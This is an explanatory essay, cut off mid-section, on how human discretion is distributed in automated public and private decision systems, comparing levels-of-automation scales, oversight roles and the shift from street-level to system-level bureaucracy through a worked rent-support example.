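# Human discretion in automated decision systems: levels of automation, maps of actors and tasks, and relationship diagrams

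## What discretion and automation mean in a decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or prepares decisions about people. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims and applications to enter a country, and companies use them to screen job applicants and approve credit. Some of the software follows rules that a person wrote, and some applies patterns that a statistical model learned from past cases. Officials usually still enter data, read scores, accept or reject recommendations and hear complaints, and at each of these points they may have discretion, which is room to judge for themselves.

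The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which federal departments use to work out whether the country's rules apply to them, counts a system as automated decision-making if it assists or replaces human judgement at any point in making a decision that can affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. Software that summarises a client's file for an officer therefore counts, even though the officer decides. Software that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age does not, since a person applying that rule would not exercise judgement either. The distinction is harder to apply to a rule such as an income limit, which looks just as mechanical but requires someone to decide what counts as income. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection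 authority for EU institutions, also covers systems that do not use artificial intelligence.

*Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) uses an earlier definition of discretion as the latitude that people with delegated responsibilities have to use their own judgement when they decide. Lawmakers delegate discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and because a complete set of rules would itself treat some people unfairly. They also keep control over it, since officials have to give reasons and a court can step in when an official goes beyond the limits of the power.

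### Why frontline officials make policy

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of how officials use this latitude, first in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and then at length in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He writes about public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion over them, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. These workers have too many cases and too few resources to treat each person individually, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Together, their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a legislature can promise help to everyone who qualifies, but if welfare offices handle claims in a way that wears applicants down, citizens experience a different policy.

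More rules do not necessarily remove discretion. Lipsky describes welfare regulations so extensive and so often revised that workers could apply only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest. He thinks discretion persists because the work is too complicated to reduce to instructions and because people want officials to respond to the human side of a situation. Discretion also supports the worker's self-respect and the client's belief that the worker can help. His evidence is observation and case material, mostly from American cities, and he concedes that readers will find exceptions.

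Two of his cases show how discretion can help and harm. Veterans Administration hospitals in the United States could not treat outpatients, except to prepare them for admission. When doctors thought a patient needed care but not a bed, they bent this rule by putting the patient on the pre-admission list. After the agency began to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, while the new outpatient programme enrolled 148 people, 51 of them directly from the old list.

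Housing staff in Boston bent a rule to the opposite effect. In December 1968, under federal pressure, the city's housing authority adopted a plan to racially integrate its projects. Staff were to offer each applicant only places in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused all the offers would go back to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees wanted to keep serving their traditional clients, elderly poor white tenants in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and found their files promptly, while other files went missing. Project managers helped by failing to report vacancies, and the plan did not work.

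Discretion lets officials fit decisions to individuals, but it also lets them treat similar people differently. Lipsky describes reformers who limit workers' discretion at some times and widen it at others, looking for a balance between compassion and impartiality. Much of automation's current appeal comes from the desire for impartiality. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, lists inconsistent decisions by low-level officials among the endemic problems that artificial intelligence could, in theory, help federal agencies address.

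### One claim, many decisions

The term "the decision" leaves out most of what happens in a decision system. In an invented example, Marta, who works shifts for two employers, claims rent support from a city that uses a benefit-review system. She fills in an online form, and software checks that no field is empty, then collects wage records and matches them to her name. A learned model scores how likely the claim is to contain an error, and the score determines whether the file goes to a fast queue or to a caseworker. Marta's goes to a caseworker, whose screen shows the score, a figure for total income and a recommendation to refuse. The caseworker refuses the claim. A supervisor checks a sample of refusals, but not this one. Software sends the refusal letter. Marta appeals, and an officer who had no part in the refusal reviews the claim.

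Suppose one of her employers appears in the wage records under two spellings, and the software counted the same wages twice. The caseworker made the refusal in the sense that nothing would have gone out without that click, but the matching step had almost entirely determined it. Each decision of this kind goes through four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and carrying out the choice. A person or a system can make a mistake or use judgement at any stage.

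The Government of Canada treats a decision as partially automated if a system makes even one of the smaller decisions that feed into the final one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out that a recommendation on a screen contains several intermediate choices about which data matter and what to infer from them. *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* uses a still smaller unit of analysis, the single task in which someone uses discretion to decide.

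The chain also involves more people than the two who met across the counter:

- The policymaker, here the city council, set the income limit and the budget.
- The system designer turned the limit into code and chose how closely two names must agree before the software treats them as one.
- The vendor sold the city the scoring model and controls its updates.
- The caseworker handles the file.
- The supervisor decides which refusals to check and how many files a caseworker should close in a day.
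- The affected person, Marta, supplies the information and can contest the result.

Most research on discretion focuses on caseworkers. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky gives too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion of their own and shape the conditions in which frontline staff use theirs. The Boston managers who held back their vacancies are an example. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) describes discretion as spread across officials, models and private vendors.

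Dedyaev also explains why the claimant belongs on the list. A working appeal procedure forces an agency to bear some of the consequences of its own errors, and it is the only means of correction an agency can build into the system itself. Other corrections come slowly and from outside, through courts, legislatures or public scandal. Michigan switched on MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, with a single administrative decision. The system falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

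### The loop labels

Writers on automation usually describe the human part in such a system with one of four phrases:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete a decision until a person acts.
- With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts with nobody taking part in the individual case.
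- With a human in command, people decide whether to use the system at all, for what purpose, and when to switch it off.

The four phrases are useful for describing a single task but of little use for describing a whole system, because all four can be true of the same one. In Marta's city, nobody takes part in matching the wage records, so the human is out of the loop. A manager watches the queues and can suspend the scoring, so the manager is on the loop. The caseworker must confirm a refusal and is therefore in the loop. The council can cancel the vendor's contract, so it is in command. If the city advertises a "human in the loop", that description is true only of the step where the caseworker confirms a refusal.

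Usage also varies. Mitrou and colleagues list full automation, humans in the loop and recommender systems (where the official may deviate from the suggested decision) as separate arrangements. But under the definitions above, a recommender system that waits for an official's answer has a human in the loop.

A more serious problem is that the labels describe a person's position in the process but not what that person can see or has time to do. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on European rules, observes that a governance document may keep a person "in the loop" while the actual workflow gives that person little time or information.

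### Discretion on paper and discretion in use

We can therefore distinguish formal from exercised discretion. Formal discretion is the freedom that rules or a job description give a person to decide. Exercised discretion is the judgement the person actually uses, and it shows in how often, and how well, they depart from the system's output (an override). Marta's caseworker had full formal discretion over the refusal but did not exercise it.

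In 2017, for example, police in Durham, England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS says some people in that position do not override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, while others feel unqualified to challenge a calculation based on specialised data.

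Overrides can also be scarce, because free housing places run out and managers tolerate only so many exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who works under a standing rule, "help the most vulnerable household first", but may depart from it a limited number of times when another household would gain more. The best policy in the model is to override only when today's gain exceeds a threshold, which is the value of saving the override for later. Suppose two periods remain and the caseworker has one override left. If half of all cases offer a gain, and those gains average 10 points of welfare, saving the override is worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 4 today but take a gain of 6. When a few rare cases promise very large gains, such as a placement that averts a safety crisis, it is better to save overrides for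 them. The caseworker's formal permission to override stays the same throughout, but how often they use it changes.

The use of discretion can also change over time. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of help when recent departures had freed places in it, and that override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. They call these results descriptive, because staffing and intake schedules could produce the same calendar pattern. They also had to infer the standing rule from past assignments, so an "override" in their data is a departure from that inferred rule.

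### Automation bias

One reason for a gap between the two kinds of discretion is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, as when the caseworker refuses Marta because the screen recommends it, even though her payslips are in the file. It also leads to errors of omission, as when the software fails to flag a missing record and the caseworker, relying on the flags, never notices.

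The EDPS presents the Durham tool as a classic case, but the evidence does not fully support that description, since officers who usually follow a score may be deferring to it or may agree with it. Telling the two apart requires looking at cases where the machine was wrong. An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, which the EDPS also cites, included such cases. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

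Automation bias is a problem of attention and trust, and it is easy to blame it for errors that have other causes. A caseworker who notices a system's error but accepts it because they have four minutes per file, or need a supervisor's signature to disagree, is not showing automation bias. Training might reduce the bias, but it will not give the caseworker more time or the authority to disagree.

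### Operating a system and overseeing it

The usual remedy for these problems is human oversight, in which someone is assigned to monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. This job is separate from using the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where software and people do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. It also divides oversight by scope. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm; systemic oversight examines many cases together and leads to changes in the software or the workflow; compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

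These are roles, and one person can hold several. Marta's caseworker operates the system when reading the file and deciding, and carries out real-time oversight when spotting the double-counted wages and correcting the total. Somebody else has to do the systemic oversight, perhaps an analyst who notices that refusals cluster among people with two employers, because the pattern isn't visible in any single file. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately by naming the people, training them and fitting the work into its structure. But when they applied their template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

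Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, holds that whether oversight works depends heavily on how an organisation designs and implements it. Overseers, like caseworkers, can have formal discretion and not use it, but some have none. In 2020 Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

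A description of a decision system has to include three things that a label such as "human in the loop" leaves out. The first is how much of each task the machine does. The second is who does which task and what that person can change. The third is how these people are connected to one another and to the software, including who can act on what, what information comes back, and who answers for the result.

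## Scales of automation and what each level leaves to people

The most widely cited scale for how much of a task a machine does comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. No robot could then do such work alone, so the practical question was how much a computer could take over between human commands. The report set out ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer, in a three-page table that later writers usually condense.

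### The ten levels

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person hands it an action to carry out | Find the options, choose one and start it |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choose among the options |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Follow the suggestion or choose another option |
| 4 | Selects one action | Do it or not |
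| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approve or withhold approval |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it and carries it out unless the person objects | Stop it in time |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Read the report and try to put mistakes right |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if the person asks | Ask what happened |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only the cases its program picks out | Read whatever reports arrive |
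| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and reports only what its program picks out | Nothing within the job itself |

Suppose a caseworker uses software to handle Marta's claim for rent support. At level 2 the software lists the caseworker's options (grant the claim, refuse it, or ask for another payslip), and at level 3 it also marks one as recommended. At level 4 the screen shows only "refuse", and the caseworker either writes the refusal or doesn't. At level 5 the software sends the refusal letter if the caseworker clicks to approve it. At level 6 the letter goes out on Friday unless the caseworker stops it. At level 7 the software sends the letters and then gives the caseworker a list of refusals. At level 8 the caseworker has to look the refusal up, and at level 9 they hear of it only if the software's settings flag the case. At level 10 the software also selects which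 claims to process.

For a busy office, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. If the caseworker never opens Marta's file, her case stays undecided at level 5, but at level 6 the system refuses it.

Many later writers use a revised list from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which differs from the 1978 list in places. At level 3, the computer suggests one option in the 1978 list, which Dawes (2020) also condenses, but narrows the options to a few in the revised list. At level 6, the person has plenty of time to object in the 1978 list but only a restricted time in the revised one. The term "level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the list.

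Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, examined who performs the functions, who has the authority to decide, and who is responsible for the outcome at each level in the newer list. They expected all three to shift steadily from the person to the computer as the level rises, but found that they do not. For example, the computer has all the authority at level 7, but the person regains a little at level 8, because they can demand to be informed, and loses it again at level 9. This pattern depends on counting a right to ask as authority. A person at level 7 receives the report without asking, so they know at least as much as a person at level 8. The information available to the person declines steadily from level 7 to level 9.

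Their general complaint is sound, though, because the scale uses one number to measure several things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in who finds and narrows the options. At level 5 the computer takes over carrying out the action. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person doesn't respond, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale also barely covers how the computer got its facts, which is where Marta's claim went wrong.

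### Rating each stage separately

Parasuraman and colleagues rated each of the four stages of a decision separately, from gathering information to carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a profile of four ratings. The ten levels describe the selection stage best, and the other stages often get only a rough rating of low, medium or high.

Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a way to decide what to automate and how far. A designer proposes a degree of automation for each stage and first asks how it would affect the performance of the people involved, then how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. They also argue that automation changes the work that remains for people. A caseworker whose software collects the wage records no longer reads payslips but has to judge whether a total on a screen looks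 right, which is a different skill.

Comparing Marta's city with an invented neighbour shows what a profile adds. Both cities would describe their systems as level 5, because the software recommends a decision and carries it out once a caseworker approves.

| Stage | Marta's city | Neighbouring city |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: software collects wage records and matches names | Low: caseworker interviews the claimant and reads the payslips |
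| Analysing it | High: software adds up income and a model scores the claim | Low: caseworker adds up income and types in the total |
| Choosing | Medium: software recommends, caseworker approves | Medium: software compares the total with the limit and recommends, caseworker approves |
| Carrying out | High: software sends the letter | High: software sends the letter |

Suppose Marta earns 900 a month from a cleaning firm and 600 from a café, and the income limit is 2,000. Her true income is 1,500, so she qualifies. In her own city, the double-counted cleaning wages bring the total to 2,400, and the software recommends refusal. The caseworker has the right to disagree but sees only the total. In the neighbouring city, the caseworker has both payslips and enters 1,500, and the software recommends payment.

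Caseworkers in the neighbouring city have more discretion, but they take longer over each claim and have more room for the inconsistency that makes automation attractive. One may accept a handwritten note from an employer where another insists on a payslip. Yet anyone who knew only that both systems were level 5 would expect them to make the same kinds of mistakes.

Averaging the four ratings would again hide which tasks are left to people. On a scale from 1 to 10, a system that collects and analyses everything but leaves the decision to people might score 9, 9, 1 and 1. A system that decides and acts on whatever a clerk types in might score 1, 1, 9 and 9. Both would average 5. The average also has no clear meaning, because nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from level 5 to level 6.

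### Who finds the options

Making a decision involves generating options and then selecting one. Endsley and Kaber (1999) separate these steps in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Their taxonomy assigns each of four roles to the human, the computer or both: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
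|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
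| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber studied intermediate levels of automation. Designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine, and people who only watched a machine lost track of what it was doing and coped badly when it failed. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described the resulting jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Intermediate levels were supposed to keep people involved, but in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, performance fell when people and computers generated options jointly.

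The rigid system is the most instructive row for discretion. The person chooses, but only from options the computer has generated. If Marta's caseworker can click only "refuse" or "refuse and recover past payments", the caseworker formally decides but can't choose the right answer. A caseworker using decision support can add "ask the employer" to the list, yet both caseworkers would count as a human in the loop.

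The order of the rows is open to question, because a higher level does not always leave the person less to decide. Selection is shared at level 6, returns to the human at level 7 and goes to the computer at level 8. The taxonomy also names only ten of the 81 ways to assign four roles to a human, a computer or both (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so a designer may well build a system that is not on the list. The columns are therefore more useful than the level numbers.

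### Types of automated administrative decision

These scales grew out of work on pilots, plant operators and robot controllers. In public administration the question is less about keeping an operator alert and more about who holds the authority to decide. Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, a doctoral thesis on Danish public authorities, includes six ideal types, each a different division of that authority between officials and a system:

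- **Minimal automation:** officials handle the case and use software for little more than writing and storing documents.
- **Data collection and presentation:** the system gathers the facts and displays them, and the official works out what they mean and decides.
- **Guidance on procedure:** the system also leads the official through the steps of the case, so it influences how the official reaches a decision but does not propose one.
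- **Suggested decisions:** the system proposes an outcome, which the official can accept or reject.
- **Automated decisions:** the system settles the individual case without an official, whose influence lies in setting it up and handling the cases it passes on.
- **Autonomous decisions:** the system settles cases and also keeps adjusting its own model on the basis of earlier ones, so that even the officials who set it up no longer fix its criteria directly.

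An ideal type is a deliberately simplified pattern used to compare real cases, and a real system often combines several. Røhl's preliminary list of ten Danish systems includes examples. Authorities expected the system for reimbursing employers for illness benefits to settle up to 80 per cent of cases without an official. Officials would handle the rest, so the same software would make the decision for some employers and support an official's decision for others. The work retention system, which municipalities use to follow up people on long-term sick leave, compiles the relevant data and leads caseworkers through a series of steps before they interview the person.

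The Danish list also suggests that officials do not limit their involvement to the hardest judgements. Røhl rates property valuation as very high in professional complexity, yet authorities expected a machine-learning system to settle many valuations by itself. Work retention has a lower rating, but caseworkers still conduct the interviews. Røhl wrote these short descriptions to choose case studies, so they cannot explain the difference.

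A later article, *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2023), reduces the types to a continuum with three main steps: the system presents data, the system also suggests a decision, or no official takes part. Røhl interviewed 43 Danish government insiders, and most of the opportunities and risks they raised seemed to depend much more on a system's place on this continuum than on its technique. That is a reason to describe a benefit system by its degree of automation before asking whether it uses rules or machine learning.

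Legal scholars are drawing similar distinctions. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) argues that administrative law can no longer rely on its old division between decisions dictated by law and those involving discretion, and proposes three categories: human, automated and hybrid. The hybrid category would have to cover everyone from a caseworker who receives organized wage records to one who sees "refuse" on the screen and clicks to accept it. *When Is a Decision Automated?*, which draws on evidence from migration and asylum, similarly finds that the categories in European legislation fit systems that replace officials better than the many that assist them.

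### Levels based on the user's role

A scale can also define each level by the person's job. SAE J3016, the standard that sets out six levels of driving automation, partly does this. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises at all times, intervenes when necessary and decides when to switch the system on or off. Bouzekri and colleagues point out that this makes the division of authority conditional, because the system has authority only after the driver switches it on.

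Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang apply the approach to AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps using tools such as a browser or a database. Their five levels take their names from the role of the user:

1. As an *operator*, the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
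2. As a *collaborator*, the user plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over parts of the task.
3. As a *consultant*, the user answers when the agent, which leads the work, asks for expertise or preferences.
4. As an *approver*, the user is involved only when the agent gets stuck or reaches a step that needs permission.
5. As an *observer*, the user can follow what the agent does and switch it off, but has no other part in the task.

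Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A designer can make a very capable agent stop and ask before each step, or let a poor one run unattended. The distinction is useful because people often read the scales as stages that systems move through as they improve.

The approver level, like the older scales, depends on a rule about which steps need permission, and whoever writes that rule has more influence over the outcome than the person who later grants permission. If an agent processed Marta's claim and needed approval only for payments above a certain sum, a refusal would never reach the caseworker. The word "user" is also a poor fit for decisions about people, because the user is the caseworker, while Marta, who bears the consequences, has no role at any of the five levels.

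### The person as an oracle

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human-in-the-loop setups using a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. The theory does not specify how the source finds the answer. The paper puts a person in the oracle's place and examines how the program's result depends on the person's answers.

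Only "real queries" count in this classification. A query is real if different answers can lead the program to different results. The person can always stop the program so that it produces nothing, but stopping does not count as a result. This gives three classes of system, apart from those that never involve a person.

In **trivial monitoring**, the program makes no real queries. It computes a total function, meaning that it determines a result for every input without the person's help, and the person can only let the result through or stop it. In **endpoint action**, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. This is a many-one reduction, which turns the whole problem into a single question. In **involved interaction**, the program can make any number of real queries, and each answer can change what it does next. This corresponds to a Turing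 reduction.

Marta's claim can pass through all three. Call the claim *x* and the caseworker's answers *f*.

- **Trivial monitoring:** the software finds an income of 2,400, compares it with the limit of 2,000 and prepares a refusal. The caseworker can send it or stop it. The only possible result is a refusal, whatever the caseworker knows.
- **Endpoint action:** the software turns the claim into a summary, *q(x)*, and asks the caseworker to grant or refuse. The result is *f(q(x))*. The caseworker can now grant the claim, but has only the summary to go on, and the summary still shows 2,400.
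- **Involved interaction:** the software asks whether two similarly spelled employers are the same firm. If the caseworker's answer, *a₁*, is yes, the total falls to 1,500. The next question depends on both the claim and that answer, and might be whether the café wages are regular. The questions continue until no discrepancy is left, and how many there will be depends on the answers.

The caseworker's knowledge reaches the step where the mistake occurred only in the last version. Chiodo and colleagues therefore argue that setups relying most on human input have the greatest potential to be safe and to reflect human values, but they add that these setups are not better in every context and make it harder to trace who caused a result.

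A system's class does not depend on the number of clicks. If the software always asked the same 20 yes-or-no questions, a designer could replace them with one question at the end that listed every combination of answers. The two versions are equivalent in theory, but the second would give a caseworker 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options to choose from. Chiodo and colleagues use this example to show that a person does not behave like an abstract oracle. They also leave several intermediate classes unnamed, including one for systems that ask once, compute a little more and then finish.

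Levels 5 and 6 both fall into the class of trivial monitoring if withholding approval merely leaves a file open, because the person can then do nothing except stop the computer. The two levels still differ in what happens when nobody acts. Levels 2 and 3 are usually endpoint action. None of the ten levels corresponds to involved interaction, because Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes a single pass from options to action. It has no level for a caseworker who works back and forth with the software.

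Applying the classes to real systems takes judgement, because the class depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Chiodo and colleagues classify the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 as trivial monitoring, although the person at the wheel could brake or steer. That label is right if the system is only the self-driving software, because taking the wheel just switches the software off. If the system is the car on the road, the label is wrong, because the person could have produced a different result by steering.

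The classes also leave out how much warning the operator gets. In this case, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the operator, and it gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. A classification by possible answers cannot distinguish this arrangement from one with a ten-second warning.

It is also hard to establish which class a system belongs to. Chiodo and colleagues note that an auditor can easily show that a person is somewhere in the process, but would have to examine every path through the program to show that it always asks something that matters. A designer could include pointless questions, such as what one plus one is, or collect a caseworker's opinion and then ignore it. Under the formal definition, a question whose answer is ignored is not a real query, but a caseworker cannot tell from the screen that the answer will be ignored.

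### Do discrete levels mislead?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether scales of this kind do more harm than good. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, opposed them in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It thought that levels encouraged people to see autonomy as a property of a machine, when every such system is a partnership of people and software. A system can also be at several levels at once, because some of its functions may need a person while others run unattended. The board recommended that the department stop debating levels and ask which decisions to delegate to whom, at which rank and in which phase of a mission.

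The stage model solves part of this problem by rating each of a system's four stages separately, but even a single stage contains many tasks, which may be automated to different degrees. Marta's city, for example, gathers wage records automatically, but her landlord's letter may arrive on paper and wait for a clerk.

David Kaber, who helped create the 1999 taxonomy, reopened the argument in 2018 in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber questioned assumptions behind the levels, above all that designers can predict how people will perform with a system from its level, and called for more detailed models of what people and machines do together. The journal published a series of replies.

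Mica Endsley, who co-wrote the 1999 taxonomy, defended levels as a central design choice because they determine a person's role and therefore how well that person can follow what is going on. Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, likewise thought that stages and levels remained useful after twenty years. The argument rests on a pattern across many experiments, in which more automation tends to improve routine work but make people worse at coping when the automation fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning replied that this pattern had not held up well in realistic settings such as simulated control rooms, and wondered whether it was time to give up on levels altogether.

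Christopher Miller took a position between these, arguing that even a good scale loses information because it reduces a relationship with many dimensions to a few named categories. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich wanted designers to ask how the person and the machine depend on each other as they work, rather than how to divide the work between them.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects instead that the ten-level scale treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020) puts the two on separate axes and urges designers to aim for a high degree of both. In Marta's city, the software could still collect every record while letting the caseworker see each wage entry behind the total and strike out a duplicate. This would give the caseworker more control without reducing the work the software does.

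Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control can go together holds for whole systems but not for single permissions. The software either can send a refusal without a caseworker's approval or it cannot, so no design can give both the software and the caseworker the final decision on the same letter. A system can combine high automation with high control when people exercise that control at another step, as when the caseworker corrects the total before the software applies the limit.

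Much of the dispute is easier to settle if permission is separated from influence. Permissions are discrete, because someone configures the software either to wait for approval or to go ahead, and either to allow an entry outside the menu or to forbid it. Categories describe these settings accurately, and the columns of Endsley and Kaber's table and the difference between levels 5 and 6 are still good ways to state them. How far a recommendation sways a caseworker is a matter of degree, and depends on how much time they have, what the screen shows and how hard it is for them to disagree. Two offices with identical permissions can differ widely in all of these, so a level gives designers at best a rough forecast of behaviour.

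The critics argue convincingly against using a single number for a whole system. A level is informative when it refers to one task at one stage and is accompanied by what happens if nobody acts and how long the person has to decide. For the refusal of Marta's claim, that would mean recording that the software recommends and the caseworker approves, that the file waits if the caseworker does nothing, and that the caseworker has four minutes.

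## Where discretion goes when a decision is automated

A level of automation does not specify who decided how the software should do the task. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines this question in two parts of Dutch government where officials once decided every case by hand. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved from the officials who dealt with citizens to the people who designed the systems.

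Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three forms of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, a term they take from Lipsky, officials meet citizens and decide each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that structures or proposes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, computers settle the routine cases, while the staff build the systems, manage the output or deal with questions and objections.

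### Student grants and traffic fines

Officials of the Dutch State Student Grants Department originally decided whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of parents who ran small shops without proper accounts. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could also afford university. The main check on the officials' decisions was a superior's signature.

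In the mid-1960s the department installed its first computers, which stored information and printed the officers' decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the officer accepted or rejected it, in practice by pressing a button. The Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the assessment rules in great detail, and clerks who typed in application forms replaced the officers. The computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. After another reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data and the clerks began to disappear.

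Speeding fines changed more abruptly. A police officer who stopped a driver could give a warning instead of a ticket. If the driver got a ticket and didn't pay, a public prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced an information system. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central collection agency's computers used the data to issue fines. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

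| Form | Who decides the case | What the official can still change | Who writes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | The grants officer or police officer | Whether to pay or fine, and how much | Lawmakers in broad terms; officials fill in the rest |
| Screen-level | The computer, with or without an official's confirmation | At most, whether to accept the proposal; otherwise only how to enter the data | Lawmakers in detail; designers translate the law into software |
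| System-level | The computer, using data from applicants, cameras or other agencies | Nothing, unless the person objects | Lawmakers in detail; designers, legal staff and IT experts choose definitions and links |

Screen-level bureaucracy covers two different jobs. A grants officer in the early 1980s could reject the computer's proposal, while a clerk after 1986 could only type in a form. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the officer's computer waited for approval and the clerk's computer did the whole job, so staff at an agency that calls itself screen-level may or may not have any choice about the outcome.

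### Why automating one step changes the others

Bovens and Zouridis attribute the shift to a chain reaction in which automating one step of a decision requires an agency to standardise the steps before it. Suppose Marta's city starts by automating only its letters. A letter template needs a fixed list of outcomes and reasons, so every claim has to end in one of them. Caseworkers then need fixed criteria for assigning a reason. Those criteria determine which facts the city needs, so the application form can ask for only those. If the café paid Marta two months' wages in one month, a caseworker who interviewed her could have heard about it and allowed for it, but the form has no box for it.

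When a decision is automated, designers make in advance, for everyone, judgements that caseworkers used to make one claim at a time. They choose the categories, data, thresholds and exceptions. For example, designers who coded the Dutch rules on student travel expenses had to adopt one reading of the law, which an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the successors of street-level officials. A designer's mistake affects far more people than a caseworker's, but it can also be corrected for all of them at once.

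A single choice of threshold can determine how many cases officials review. The Dutch tax administration receives about 11 million income tax returns a year. According to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), computers decide some 90 per cent of them, and a preset list of fraud-risk rules selects the rest for officials to review. If the people who maintain that list changed it to select 9 per cent instead of 10, officials would review about 110,000 fewer returns a year.

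The city's software has its own threshold in the step that matches employers' names. Suppose it scores each pair of similar names from 0 to 100 and treats pairs that score above a cutoff as one employer. Of the 30,000 claims the city handles in a year, 2,000 contain the same employer under two spellings.

- **With a cutoff of 95**, the software recognises 800 of these duplicates. In the other 1,200 claims, including Marta's, it counts the same wages twice.
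- **With a cutoff of 85**, it misses only 100 duplicates. But it also merges 300 pairs of employers that really are different, so it understates those claimants' incomes and may pay some who don't qualify.

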